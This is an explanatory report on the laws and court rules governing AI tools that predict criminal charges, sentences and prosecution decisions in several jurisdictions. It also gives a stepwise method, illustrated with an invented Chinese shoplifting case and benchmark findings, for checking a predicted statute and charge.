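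Public approval is poor evidence that oversight works, because it is almost as high when a judge merely signs off on a prediction as when the judge reviews it carefully. A court that wants to know whether its judges actually review predictions has to examine how they use them, as field trials of judges using such tools try to do.

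## What laws and court rules allow a prediction tool to do

To tell whether its judges review predictions properly, a court first needs to know whether the rules permit the prediction and what review they require. Anyone about to turn on a tool needs to know whether it may be used for the decision at hand, who may consult it, whether a person must make the decision, whether someone must record the tool's use, and whether the rules on these points are binding. Whether a rule is binding affects how much weight it carries, and several of the best-known rules are drafts or policy statements.

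### The legal force of the rules

In China, the main text is the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Courts nationwide have worked under it since December 2022, but it is a policy document rather than a statute, and it gives defendants no remedy if a judge ignores it. AI models have changed a great deal since then, but the court's president, Zhang Jun, restated the document's central rule in a report to the National People's Congress in March 2026. According to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026), he said that AI must keep an "assistive" role in trials and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility.

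The EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689 (European Union, 2024), is binding law, but its main duties for this kind of tool do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. Under the Act's 2024 wording, systems that reached the market before the start date are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendment also clarifies the scope of this grace period, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. A court that bought a sentence predictor in 2026 might therefore use it for years before the Act's oversight duty applied.

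The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* of 9 October 2026 sets out what the judiciary of England and Wales expects when courts adopt AI. It complements the judiciary's 2025 guidance for individual judges, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, and neither document is legislation.

India's national rules are still a proposal. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026* (2026) appeared in draft on 3 June 2026, with less than three weeks for comments, and the Hindi newspaper Jagran still described them as a draft in late November. They would take effect only when a chief justice issues a notification, and each High Court's chief justice would decide for the courts in that jurisdiction. The final rules could therefore bind trial courts in some states but not others.

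The High Court of Kerala, a state in southern India, has had its own policy on AI tools in district courts since July 2025. The Universidad de los Andes' catalogue entry, *Policy Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools in District Judiciary*, lists it as internal. Violations carry penalties, according to Telangana Today's *AI tools not for decision making* (2025), so a district judge has good reason to treat it as binding.

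Brazil's National Council of Justice, which supervises most of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025, and those courts must follow it.

The United States has no single rule on AI in the courts, because each court system largely governs itself. New York's state courts have had an interim policy since October 2025. CADE's *New York courts adopt interim policy on AI use* reports that it covers every judge and employee, including their official work on personal devices. The federal courts' administrative office circulated interim guidance in July 2025 that cautions against delegating decisions to AI. Virginia passed a statute on AI tools in criminal justice the same year. It leaves decisions on prosecution, adjudication and sentencing to the responsible official and requires a human decision-maker to be involved in each one.

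### Whether a tool may predict this decision

China's Opinions are the most permissive of these texts. Under Article 8, courts are to support software that recommends laws and similar cases and assists with every type of case. Article 10 also provides for warnings about decisions that deviate from the usual standard, and Article 11 lists "litigation prediction" among the services for resolving disputes. No article sets stricter rules for criminal cases. But under Article 5, AI may never decide in the judge's place, however far the technology advances, and its results serve only as reference.

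Regulation 16 of the Indian draft, by contrast, forbids courts to deploy AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", which, as worded, covers predicting the charge of conviction or the sentence. Regulation 20, however, treats AI output on "adjudicative or sentencing questions" as advice that a judge must evaluate independently. The draft does not define a dispute outcome. If software learns from past sentences and shows a judge "fourteen months", it has made a forecast, though a vendor could argue that the figure is only advice on a sentencing question. The ban would achieve little if that label were enough to avoid it. Until the final text settles the point, a court would be safer to assume that the ban applies.

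A tool outside Regulation 16 would still have to be explainable. The draft prohibits opaque systems wherever they may materially affect a person's liberty, and it defines explainability as a comprehensible account of the reasoning, factors and weightings behind an output. A classifier that only ranks charges would not meet this requirement. A language model can always produce an account, but Posner has pointed out that it is unclear whether the reasons a model writes drive its decisions.

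Kerala's policy bars judges from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment, according to Bar and Bench's *In a first, Kerala High Court issues policy for use of AI*. That rules out showing a judge a recommended sentence before the decision. The policy is less clear about a prediction shown after the judge has settled on a sentence. A judge who had settled on nine months and kept to it would have reached that sentence unaided, but this would not be true of a judge who changed it to eleven after seeing the prediction.

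In England and Wales, AI may not determine the outcome of a case or displace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. Whether an advisory forecast displaces discretion depends on how the judge uses it. There are few examples to judge from, because the judiciary's pilots have covered tasks such as summaries, transcripts, redaction and chronologies. A sentence predictor would have to pass a steering group, chaired by the lead judge for AI, that assesses legal, ethical and security issues before any new use proceeds. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access. A judge who pastes the facts into a public chatbot and asks for a likely sentence would therefore break the policy, whether or not the answer displaced the judge's discretion.

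Brazil allows prediction tools in criminal cases under certain conditions. A 2020 resolution discouraged the use of AI models in criminal matters, especially models that suggest predictive decisions. A 2025 resolution classes a system as high-risk if it characterises facts as crimes or reaches conclusions on how the law applies to particular facts, which closely describes charge prediction. High-risk systems need an impact assessment and continuing monitoring.

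Brazil's resolution also prohibits software that rates people's traits or behaviour to predict offending as a basis for judicial decisions, and India's draft prohibits scores for reoffending and flight risk. Approval of a supplier's sentence predictor would not cover a risk assessment module added later.

### The EU's high-risk category

The AI Act allows "high-risk" systems to be sold and used if they meet certain requirements. Annex III lists the high-risk uses. Point 8(a) covers systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to particular facts. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, interprets this wording with examples. Such guidelines are not binding.

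| Software for a judge | Classification in the draft | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Searches case law by keyword or area of law | Outside the category | Retrieves sources without interpreting them |
| Sorts new claims by type, such as contract or inheritance | Exempt | Narrow procedural or preparatory task |
| Sorts claims and recommends whether to admit them | High-risk | Makes a substantive assessment close to the decision |
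| Lists facts in the file that a finished draft judgment has not addressed | Exempt | Improves completed human work without suggesting an answer |
| Selects laws and precedents from the facts and suggests how they apply | High-risk | Helps apply the law to the facts |
| Drafts the reasoning and decision | High-risk | Helps with both interpretation and application |

A tool that predicts the applicable article from the facts belongs with the high-risk examples. The Commission describes applying the law as bringing the presented facts under the applicable legal provisions, which is what such a tool does. A tool qualifies even if it helps with only one element of the assessment, so software that predicted only the charge would still qualify. Software that predicts the sentence should qualify too, since choosing a penalty within the range also means applying law to facts.

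A developer also could not avoid the category by dividing the product into harmless parts. One example in the draft is a tool that groups recurring facts, finds similar past cases and uses their outcomes to prepare text for the decision. The grouping function alone could be exempt as preparation, but the Commission classifies the three functions together because their joint output may influence the judgment. By the same reasoning, the category would include a language model that searches statutes and precedents to make a prediction, even though it excludes a plain search engine.

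Adding a human reviewer does not change the classification either. The draft classifies a system by its purpose, and requires human oversight once the system is high-risk. A supplier therefore cannot justify treating a sentence predictor as low-risk on the grounds that a judge always makes the final decision.

The Act does exempt a listed system in four situations, provided it does not profile people:

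- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
- It prepares for an assessment.

The exemption for detecting deviations might cover a deviation alert, because the judge has already drafted the sentence when the warning appears. That depends on what "proper human review" means, and on whether displaying the predicted term influences the judge in a way the exemption does not permit. The closest example in the Commission's draft is software that lists facts a judgment has overlooked. It falls under the exemption for improving completed work, provided it does not suggest how the judge should resolve any of those facts. An alert that shows a predicted term of fourteen months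 next to the judge's draft of nine suggests an answer, so relying on either exemption would be risky for a provider. However, the provider itself initially assesses whether an exemption applies.

### The oversight duty in Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The person in charge of oversight must be able to

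- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it.

Article 26 also requires the organisation that uses the system, here the court, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A judge's office confers the authority. Competence is harder to show, because a judge who knows theft law well may not know that a tool was trained on few cases with co-defendants.

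Article 14 requires that people be "able to" oversee a tool, so a tool with clear documentation, a warning about automation bias and an override button could satisfy much of the article even if no judge ever overrode a prediction. The Act's recitals add that final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity, but recitals explain a law and create no separate duty.

For remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd, Article 14 generally forbids acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Legislators set no such minimum for a judge who reads a predicted charge or sentence.

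### Prosecutors, defence lawyers and court managers

Most of these rules cover courts, which leaves a gap when a prosecutor chooses the charge. The European Commission's draft generally places prosecutors under law enforcement, in point 6 of Annex III. That point lists assessing who may become a victim, polygraphs, evaluating evidence, assessing the risk of offending, and profiling, but not predicting the charge that fits a set of facts. Unless a charge prediction tool also evaluates the evidence or profiles the suspect, it may not be high-risk when a prosecutor uses it, although the same tool would be high-risk if a judge used it.

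The exception is a prosecutor who also counts as a judicial authority. According to the Commission, this depends on the purpose of the system and on how independent the prosecutor is under national law. On independence, the Commission points to EU Court of Justice judgments about who may issue a European arrest warrant. The court held that German prosecutors' offices did not qualify, because the executive could influence their decisions in individual cases, but it accepted Lithuania's Prosecutor General. If regulators followed these judgments closely, a charge predictor could be high-risk in Lithuania but not in Germany. This seems perverse, since a prosecutor open to political influence arguably needs more oversight. A prosecution service that wants to avoid the uncertainty could meet the high-risk requirements voluntarily.

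China's Opinions set duties for the people's courts but not for prosecutors, and the English position statement guides the judiciary, the courts service and the Ministry of Justice. Neither document provides a rule for prosecutors who want to consult a charge predictor. Virginia's statute is broader because it applies to prosecution as well as sentencing.

Defence lawyers have the most freedom to use prediction tools. The Commission's draft excludes software for parties and their lawyers from point 8(a), because parties and lawyers do not act on behalf of a court. The Indian draft would let lawyers use AI but require them to declare when it helped prepare a document for the court. They would probably not have to declare a forecast used only to advise a client.

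A court's managers may also want to see predictions. Article 5 of China's Opinions allows AI results to serve as a reference for "judicial supervision and management" as well as for adjudication. It also gives every user the right to decline AI assistance or stop using it. But if managers run the comparison, they are arguably the users, and the judge's right to decline may not prevent it. A court should decide in advance whether a judge's superiors will see the prediction, since that may affect how free the judge feels to depart from it.

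### Records of use

Rules differ on what records must be kept. China's Opinions require AI systems to be traceable and open to examination, but they do not require judges to note in the case file that a prediction was displayed. The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to log events automatically and courts to keep the logs for at least six months. These logs could show that a judge opened a prediction, but not how the judge assessed it.

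In Brazil, a court's internal system must automatically record when generative AI helps to write a judicial decision, but the judge chooses whether to mention it in the decision. English guidance does not generally require judges to describe the preparatory work behind a judgment. The Indian draft would require each court to keep a register of its approved systems, with their audits and incidents, and to declare its use of AI on a standard form. A record can exist without the defendant ever seeing it, so a duty to keep records does not settle whether the defence must be told of a prediction.

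Kerala's policy is more useful for checking oversight because it requires courts to keep audit logs of the tools they used and how they verified the output, as Storyboard18's *No AI Verdicts* (2025) reports. The Philippines, which is not one of these six jurisdictions, goes further in cases where its framework requires disclosure. According to the law firm Cruz Marcelo, the disclosure must state the tool and its version, the purpose and extent of its use, and the level of human control, and must confirm that the court has preserved the output for later review.

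The table compares the answers for a tool that predicts charges or sentences.

| Jurisdiction | May a court use it? | Who is covered? | Must a person decide? | Record of use | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes, for reference | Courts | Yes | Traceable systems, no note in the case file | National court policy |
| European Union | Yes, as a high-risk system | Judges; prosecutors in some cases | Yes, with effective oversight | Automatic logs | Law; duties start in December 2027 |
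| England and Wales | Only an approved tool, and only as support | Judiciary | Yes | No general duty to describe preparatory work | Policy and guidance |
| India | Draft bars outcome prediction but mentions sentencing advice | Courts and tribunals | Yes | Register and declaration; audit logs in Kerala | Draft; Kerala's policy in force |
| Brazil | Yes, as a high-risk system | Courts | Yes | Automatic entry when generative AI helps draft | Binding on most courts |
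| United States | No national rule | Varies; all judges and staff in New York | Yes in New York and Virginia | Varies | State law, court policies and guidance |

### How much checking counts as a human decision

All six jurisdictions have rules that reserve the decision for a person, but none specifies how much that person must do. Suppose a judge opens a theft file, sees a recommendation of fourteen months, looks at the first page for ten seconds and signs. Under China's Opinions, the judge made the decision and is responsible for it, the recommendation was formally only a reference, and nothing in the text identifies a breach. Virginia's statute requires the "involvement" of a human decision-maker, and a signature arguably meets that requirement.

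The English wording looks stricter. It requires every AI output to be "reviewed, verified and approved by the responsible judicial office holder" (quoted in Rose, 2026, *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use*). This works well for a transcript, which a judge can compare with the recording, or a case citation, which a judge can look up. It is unclear how a judge would verify a predicted sentence. The judge could check that the tool had the right facts and that a predicted fourteen months lies within the sentencing range, but would have no independent source against which to check the number itself. The English pilots also examined how much human checking AI output needs, but results from transcription and redaction are unlikely to apply to forecasts.

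The Indian draft comes closest to a definition. Its "human in the loop" process includes mandatory "human review, supervision and verification", with final authority and responsibility resting with a person. Regulation 8 calls for "reasonable care" in verifying an output's accuracy, but lets the responsible officer waive verification by recording reasons in writing. If "heavy caseload" counted as a reason, officers could waive verification routinely. The waiver probably could not excuse a judge from evaluating a sentencing recommendation, because that duty appears in Regulation 20, which no authority may relax. An officer could then skip checking an output's accuracy but would still have to evaluate it independently, and the draft does not explain how to do that without checking its accuracy.

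Declaring a tool's output non-binding does not ensure that a judge will scrutinise it. Under the Council of Europe's draft guidelines, the output of generative AI is never binding and everyone has effective access to a human judge. A judge who copied every recommendation would still comply with the first principle, because nothing obliged the judge to copy them.

There are good reasons for leaving the standard open. A ten-minute minimum might be ample for an admitted shoplifting but far too short for a disputed fraud, and a judge could leave the file open for the required time without reading it. Judicial independence also makes legislators reluctant to prescribe how a judge should think. But without a fixed standard, an appeal court may be unable to tell a careful decision from one copied from the tool, especially when a language model has written the reasons. Public pressure is unlikely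 to solve this problem, because people in the experiments by Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues were satisfied even with minimal review.

A court can reduce the problem by requiring, in its own instructions, a record that another person can inspect, much as Kerala does with its audit logs. An entry that reads "Prediction verified" proves only that someone typed it. An appeal court or an auditor can compare an entry with the evidence if it names the predicted article, the element of the offence in doubt and the supporting page of the file.

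## Checking a predicted statute and charge

A prosecutor or judge can write an entry like that only after comparing the prediction with the law and the evidence. For a predicted article and charge, the comparison comes down to five checks:

1. Is the provision real, and was it in force on the date of the act?
2. Does the evidence prove each element of the offence?
3. Which neighbouring offence would fit if one fact changed?
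4. Are there several defendants or several charges?
5. Should there be a prosecution at all?

Doing the checks in this order saves work. For example, matching evidence to the elements of an offence is pointless if the legislature has repealed the article. A prosecutor has to make all five checks, while a judge normally gets the case after a prosecutor has decided the fifth check.

This section uses an invented case under Chinese law as its running example. A man hides goods worth 4,000 yuan under his coat and leaves a shop without paying. A guard grabs his sleeve at the door. The man pushes the guard, who falls, and runs off, but the police catch him a street away. A prosecutor enters the case into a prediction tool, which returns Article 264 of the Criminal Law and the charge of theft.

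### Whether the provision is real and in force

A classifier picks from a fixed list of articles, so it can't invent one, but the list may be out of date. A language model can cite an article that doesn't exist or pair a real article number with the wrong rule. The reviewer therefore has to check either kind of prediction against the current official text. For Chinese law, that is the Chinese text, because an English translation has no legal force and may not include recent amendments.

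Article numbers also change. Some of the decisions that Lu and colleagues discuss cite Articles 15 and 173 of the Criminal Procedure Law as grounds for not prosecuting. A 2018 revision moved those rules to Articles 16 and 177. A tool trained on older documents may therefore cite the right rule by its old number, which now belongs to a different rule.

China's Criminal Law generally applies the rules in force when the defendant acted, unless a later version is more lenient. The reviewer therefore needs both the text from the date of the act and the current one. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models are poor at choosing between versions. Its dataset contains 51,956 Chinese civil judgments, half decided under the Civil Code of 2021 and half under the laws it replaced. Nine models received the facts and claims from samples of these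 cases and had to identify the applicable provisions and their versions.

All nine models scored above 0.70 when the new Civil Code governed the case and below 0.25 when an earlier law did. Between 69% and 94% of each model's errors came from applying the new code to older cases. The models correctly identified which version a provision came from at least 88% of the time, so they did not lack the knowledge. A mild hint about how law applies over time raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 0.14 to 0.5, but raised Claude Opus 4.6's only from about 0.02 to 0.11.

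These were civil cases, and the effect may be smaller or larger in criminal ones. The error is still worrying, because mistakenly applying a newer, harsher law would punish the defendant under a rule that did not exist at the time of the act. Entering the date of the act may help, but it does not replace looking up the article.

Published test scores reveal little about this kind of mistake. *NitiBench+* (2026) compares the law cited in 156,650 Thai court decisions with the law in force on 1 September 2026, and finds that 50.7% of the decisions cite law that has since changed. None of the 53 legal benchmarks it covers grades a model on which version of the statute it uses. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (2026) similarly objects that such tests usually treat the applicable law as already identified and stable. According to *PoliLegalLM* (2026), some reference answers are out of date in LawBench,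 a Chinese test that takes its charge questions from CAIL2018, so a model can lose marks there for giving the current law.

Classifiers have the same difficulty, because they learn from judgments under the old text. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues tested five judgment prediction models on 31 types of statutory change and found significant limitations in how the models responded. After any amendment to an article, a court should assume the tool's predictions for it are unreliable until someone has retested them.

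### Whether the evidence proves each element

In the shop case, Article 264 exists and was in force. The reviewer next has to break theft into its elements and find evidence for each. Most Chinese criminal judges use a four-element scheme, which *Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out with theft as an example. The right-hand column applies the scheme to the invented case.

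| Element | What theft requires | Evidence in the shop case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A person aged 16 or over | Identity card |
| Object | Public or private property | The shop's stock records |
| Conduct | Stealing property of large enough value, or stealing repeatedly | Camera footage and a valuation of 4,000 yuan |
| Mental state | Intent to take the property unlawfully | Footage of the man hiding the goods |

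All four elements must be present. An and colleagues give the example of a bus passenger who picks up a wallet another passenger dropped and gets off to return it, but can't find the owner. This is not theft, because the finder took someone else's property but did not intend to keep it. If the man in the shop had put the goods in an open basket and said he forgot to pay, his mental state would be the element in doubt.

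An and colleagues tested whether charge prediction models require all four elements of a crime. They added 462 cases of innocent people to CAIL2018 and trained five classifiers on the expanded dataset. Two law graduates labelled the sentences in 685 case descriptions by element, and the researchers then deleted every sentence about one element and ran the case again. The classifiers should then have predicted innocence, but they mostly kept the original charge. BERT kept it in 92% of cases without the subject, 87% without the mental state, 83% without the object and 70% without the conduct.

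The figure for the subject is less concerning than it looks, because a description that omits the defendant's age usually concerns an adult. The figure for conduct is more concerning, because the classifier still identified the crime in most cases after the researchers removed every sentence labelled as describing what the defendant did.

The study predates today's language models, and its classifiers were much worse at interpreting text. But Wang and colleagues found a similar fault in language models in 2026, and Lu and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which legal language models returned guilty verdicts in almost all of a set of artificial cases with innocent defendants. A reviewer should not take a predicted charge as a sign that the tool found evidence for every element.

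Highlighted passages also do not prove that an element of the offence is present. One of An and colleagues' classifiers learned to associate the phrase "did not pay back" with misappropriation of company funds, where failure to repay is often part of the offence. It made the same association when the phrase described what the defendant did after the investigation began, which was legally irrelevant.

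Evidence can suggest an element of an offence without proving it. In one of Lu and colleagues' cases, an official in a county livestock bureau helped his nephew get a subsidy of 100,000 yuan for a sheep farm that did not qualify. Investigators alleged joint embezzlement. The official denied any intent to take the money and had never held it, and after two rounds of further investigation the prosecutors dropped the case for insufficient evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, identified the same evidence but treated the official's help with the application as conclusive proof of intent. A reviewer can guard against this error by writing down what the defendant would say about each element and which evidence rebuts it.

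### Offences that differ by one fact

The evidence in the shop case proves theft, but the correct charge may be robbery. Under Article 269, a thief who uses or threatens violence on the spot to keep the goods, resist arrest or destroy evidence is guilty of robbery under Article 263.

| Finding about the push | Article | Charge | Basic range |
|---|---|---|---|
| No violence in the legal sense | 264 | Theft | Up to 3 years |
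| Violence to resist arrest | 269, applying 263 | Robbery | 3 to 10 years |

(Anyone adapting this example should check the articles and ranges against the current official text, as with any other citation.)

The push may not count as violence. Guidance issued by the Supreme People's Court in 2016 lets courts disregard slight force used only to break free, if any injury it causes falls below the legal grade of "minor injury". The prosecutor therefore needs the guard's medical report, the camera footage and the guard's account of how he fell. If the guard was only bruised, theft may be the right charge, although a tool that overlooked the push would have predicted it by luck. If he broke his wrist, robbery becomes much more likely, and a sentence forecast for theft would start from the wrong range.

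A tool can miss the push in two ways. It may give the push no weight even though the description it received mentions it, and a reviewer can detect this by reading the description. Or the person or software that summarised the file may have left the push out. The prediction then fits the description, so a reviewer has to read the guard's statement or watch the footage to find the mistake.

An and colleagues tested classifiers on almost exactly this change. They took 200 theft cases and added a detail that should have turned each into robbery. In one version the thief sprayed security guards with pepper, and in the other he hurt his pursuers with a switchblade. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model still predicted theft.

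| Model | Pepper spray | Switchblade |
|---|---|---|
| TopJudge | 63.5 | 36.0 |
| FewShot | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| BiLSTM | 77.5 | 47.0 |
| BERT | 88.0 | 26.0 |
| Lawformer | 59.5 | 33.5 |

The law treats both details as violence, but the models responded to the knife far more often. An and colleagues conclude that the models had probably memorised common wording rather than learned the legal rule. They saw the same pattern with forcible seizure (snatching property), which becomes robbery if the offender is armed. BERT kept the original charge in 14.5% of cases when the offender carried a knife, but in 88% when he carried a baton, which is still a more conspicuous detail than a push.

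Current language models handle ordinary words much better, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The method is still useful, and a prosecutor's office can apply it to any tool before buying it. Staff could take fifty old theft files, add one sentence about force to each, and count how many predictions change. They should try both obvious and unusual wording, and add sentences that make no legal difference to check whether the prediction changes when it shouldn't.

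Two offences may differ in the defendant's role rather than the act. Lu and colleagues describe a village officer who fabricated compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini 3.1 Pro classed him as a state functionary and recommended prosecuting him for corruption, which has a threshold of 30,000 yuan. A reviewer who checked only the amount would have agreed. However, the prosecutors found that distributing this kind of compensation was not state work. The relevant offence was therefore embezzlement by company personnel, which has a threshold of 60,000 yuan, so he had committed no crime.

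### Common and rare charges

A tool is more likely to confuse two offences if its training data contains few examples of one of them. Macro-F1 reflects such errors better than accuracy does. Of the language models that Lu and colleagues tested on CAIL2018 charges, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest macro-F1, at 0.84. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher. A reviewer also needs to know which charges a model gets wrong, and a single average doesn't show this.

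*ASP2LJ* (2025) compares ordinary cases with a set of 120 rare Chinese cases, both criminal and civil. GPT-4 predicted the right charge in 88.1% of ordinary criminal cases at first instance and 83.5% of rare ones. Qwen1.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 86.2% to 75.9%. Both models are now old and the rare set is small, so the comparison only suggests that smaller models may lose more accuracy on rare cases than larger ones.

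Trained classifiers can do much worse on rare charges than their overall accuracy suggests. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the LADAN classifier on the larger version of CAIL2018 and tested it on a different set of Chinese judgments. It predicted the charge correctly in 95.7% of cases, but its macro-F1, which gives every charge equal weight, was only 52.9%. Li and colleagues note that the cases most prone to misjudgment often involve infrequent crimes.

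A classifier trained on very few cases of an offence will tend to predict a more common one that resembles it, so many of these mistakes look like routine predictions of theft or fraud. A reviewer who looks harder only at the rare charges the tool predicts will miss them. The reviewer should have a list of the rare offences closest to each common charge, and the supplier should be able to say how many training cases the tool had for each.

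### Several defendants or several charges

Suppose a friend of the thief was waiting outside the shop to carry the goods. She may be guilty of theft as an accomplice, but if she neither planned nor joined in any violence, the push should not make her guilty of robbery. A tool that returns one charge for the whole narrative cannot give her and the thief different charges. The reviewer has to separate what each person did, knew and agreed to, then repeat the earlier checks for each of them.

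Prediction tools have little training data on cases with several defendants or several charges. CAIL2018 and other datasets leave out cases with co-defendants. Cui and colleagues list six Chinese datasets whose makers removed cases with several defendants or several charges to simplify the task. In one dataset that kept cases with more than one charge, they made up 3.56% of the total. Li and colleagues also excluded cases with several defendants, because reviewing them was too complex.

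A defendant can also commit more than one offence. In an example from AR-BENCH, a drunk taxi driver drove on the wrong side of the road and hit a car, then kicked and punched when the police took him to hospital for a blood test. The court convicted him of dangerous driving and obstruction of official duties. Li and colleagues produced a faulty version of the judgment that mentions only the driving. They found that models did poorly at correcting such omissions but did well when a judgment named the wrong charge.

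A predicted charge of dangerous driving can be correct, with nothing about it that looks wrong, even when another offence is missing. To find the missing offence, the reviewer can go through the facts in order and ask which charge accounts for each harmful act. If the facts include blows at the hospital and no charge covers them, either the prosecutor has left out an offence or there is a reason not to charge it, and the file should record which.

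### Whether there should be a prosecution

Even when a predicted charge is correct, prosecutors must still decide whether to prosecute. Lu and colleagues' study of prosecution decisions is the most direct test of whether language models can help with that choice. It covers 4,630 decisions on 190 charges, dating from January 2014 to March 2026 and drawn from all 31 provincial-level regions of mainland China. Each model received information about the suspect, an account of the proceedings, and the facts with a list of evidence. In the table below, the first column gives macro-F1 on the ordinary charge task for comparison, and the other columns give F1 scores for prosecution and the three kinds of non-prosecution.

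| Model | Charge in CAIL2018 | Prosecute | Insufficient evidence | Not criminal | Discretionary non-prosecution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.35 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.45 |

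All five models did well on cases that prosecutors took to court and much worse on those they dropped. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score for prosecuted cases, 0.93, and one of the worst for cases where the conduct was not criminal. A supplier could quote the 0.93 truthfully and still mislead an office whose main worry is charging innocent people.

In one case, a driver caused a fatal accident, gave himself up, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the offence and the surrender but treated the mitigating facts only as reasons for a lighter sentence. The prosecutors decided that these facts together justified no punishment at all, and used their discretion not to prosecute.

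Lu and colleagues then tested several ways to improve the results on a sample of 100 cases, 25 of each type. More computing time for reasoning helped some models and harmed others, with GPT-5.4's score for discretionary cases falling to 0.24 at the highest setting. Showing the model one example of each decision usually helped, but no model scored above 0.73 for discretionary cases.

The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding correct answers, and varied the share of discretionary cases in the training set. When that share was 55%, the model's recall for these cases rose from 16% to 95%, but its precision fell from 37% to 14%, so about six in seven of the cases it marked for discretionary non-prosecution belonged elsewhere. The model had learned to give that answer more often, but not to tell when it was correct. An office that asks a supplier what share of droppable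 cases a tool finds should also ask what share of its suggestions to drop a case are wrong.

A low score on discretionary cases shows that the model can't be relied on to reproduce existing practice, so it would be a poor filter for choosing which cases a prosecutor looks at. The score doesn't prove that the model was too harsh, because the model is graded against what the prosecutors decided, and another office might have decided differently.

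In the shop case, the decision to prosecute depends on the push. If the man committed theft, had no earlier offences and the goods were returned, a prosecutor could reasonably consider dropping the case. Dropping it would be much harder to justify for robbery, which carries a three-year minimum sentence. A tool that overlooked the push could therefore recommend too lenient an outcome, and a review that looked only for overly harsh predictions would miss the error.

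### Why test scores overstate the help at the charging stage

A prosecutor decides on a charge using witness statements, police reports and whatever the suspect has said. Most tests instead give the software a judge's finished account of the facts. Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Legal Fact Prediction* that such facts are hard to obtain early in a case.

In the shop case, a judge who convicts the man of robbery will probably write that he "used violence to resist arrest", because the judgment has to show that Article 269 applies. A judge who convicts him of theft may write that he "broke free and ran", or leave out the push. A model given these descriptions can predict the charge almost perfectly from the judge's wording. Before the trial, the file may contain only the guard's statement that the man shoved him and the man's statement that the guard slipped.

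Medvedeva and McBride examined 171 papers and found only seven that used text suitable for predicting a future decision. They also cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights, in which models predicted whether the court would find a violation. The best model had an F1 score of 0.92 on facts from the final judgments and 0.64 on facts the court published before deciding.

That large drop may not carry over to Chinese criminal cases. A human rights court rules on contested questions of principle, while most thefts are straightforward, and an early police report of an admitted theft may differ little from the judgment. I expect the drop to be small for admitted offences and large where the charge depends on a disputed fact, but nobody seems to have measured it for Chinese charges.

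Leaving out dropped cases also inflates scores, because a tool tested only on prosecuted cases loses no marks for failing to answer "no charge". Lu and colleagues' dataset includes dropped cases, but its descriptions of the facts have the same problem as those in other datasets, because they come from documents that prosecutors wrote to announce their decisions. The researchers removed phrases that gave away the answer, but they also had legal experts add to descriptions that were too brief to support the decision, which makes the decision easier to infer. Models would probably do worse on the untidy files that prosecutors receive.

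An office can get a more realistic estimate of a tool's accuracy by running it on the office's own closed cases, using only the documents that existed on the day someone chose the charge. The sample should include cases the office dropped.

### Models that look for errors in a judgment

Software can check a person's written decision for mistakes instead of predicting a charge. AR-BENCH tests this on 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments. Li and colleagues altered some of them to introduce errors in the charge, prison term or fine. They asked 14 language models whether each judgment contained an error, what type it was, and what the correct version should say.

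| Model | Found whether there was an error, accuracy | Corrected the error, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3% | 72.6% |
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0% | 74.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4% | 50.9% |
| Farui-Plus (legal model) | 48.1% | 52.7% |
| LawLLM-7B (legal model) | 26.3% | 31.3% |

The models were better at detecting errors than at correcting them, so an error warning deserves more trust than the replacement charge that comes with it. The two specialist legal models were the worst at detection, so the label "legal" on a product is no evidence of quality.

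Giving Qwen3-Max the text of the law did not help it detect errors. Its accuracy was 97.1% when it received the facts, the judgment and sound reasoning, and fell to 95.8% when the full text of the relevant articles was added. A reviewer still has to read the articles, even if the tool was given their text.

Li and colleagues also compared Qwen3-Max with human annotators on 150 judgments. For correcting errors, the annotators had a macro-F1 of 70.1% and the model 53.8%. For detecting errors, the annotators scored 49.5% and the model 48.5%. These low detection scores may reflect the sample. If nearly all 150 judgments contained errors, even a near-perfect reviewer would score just under 50%, because macro-F1 averages in a zero for the missing class of sound judgments.

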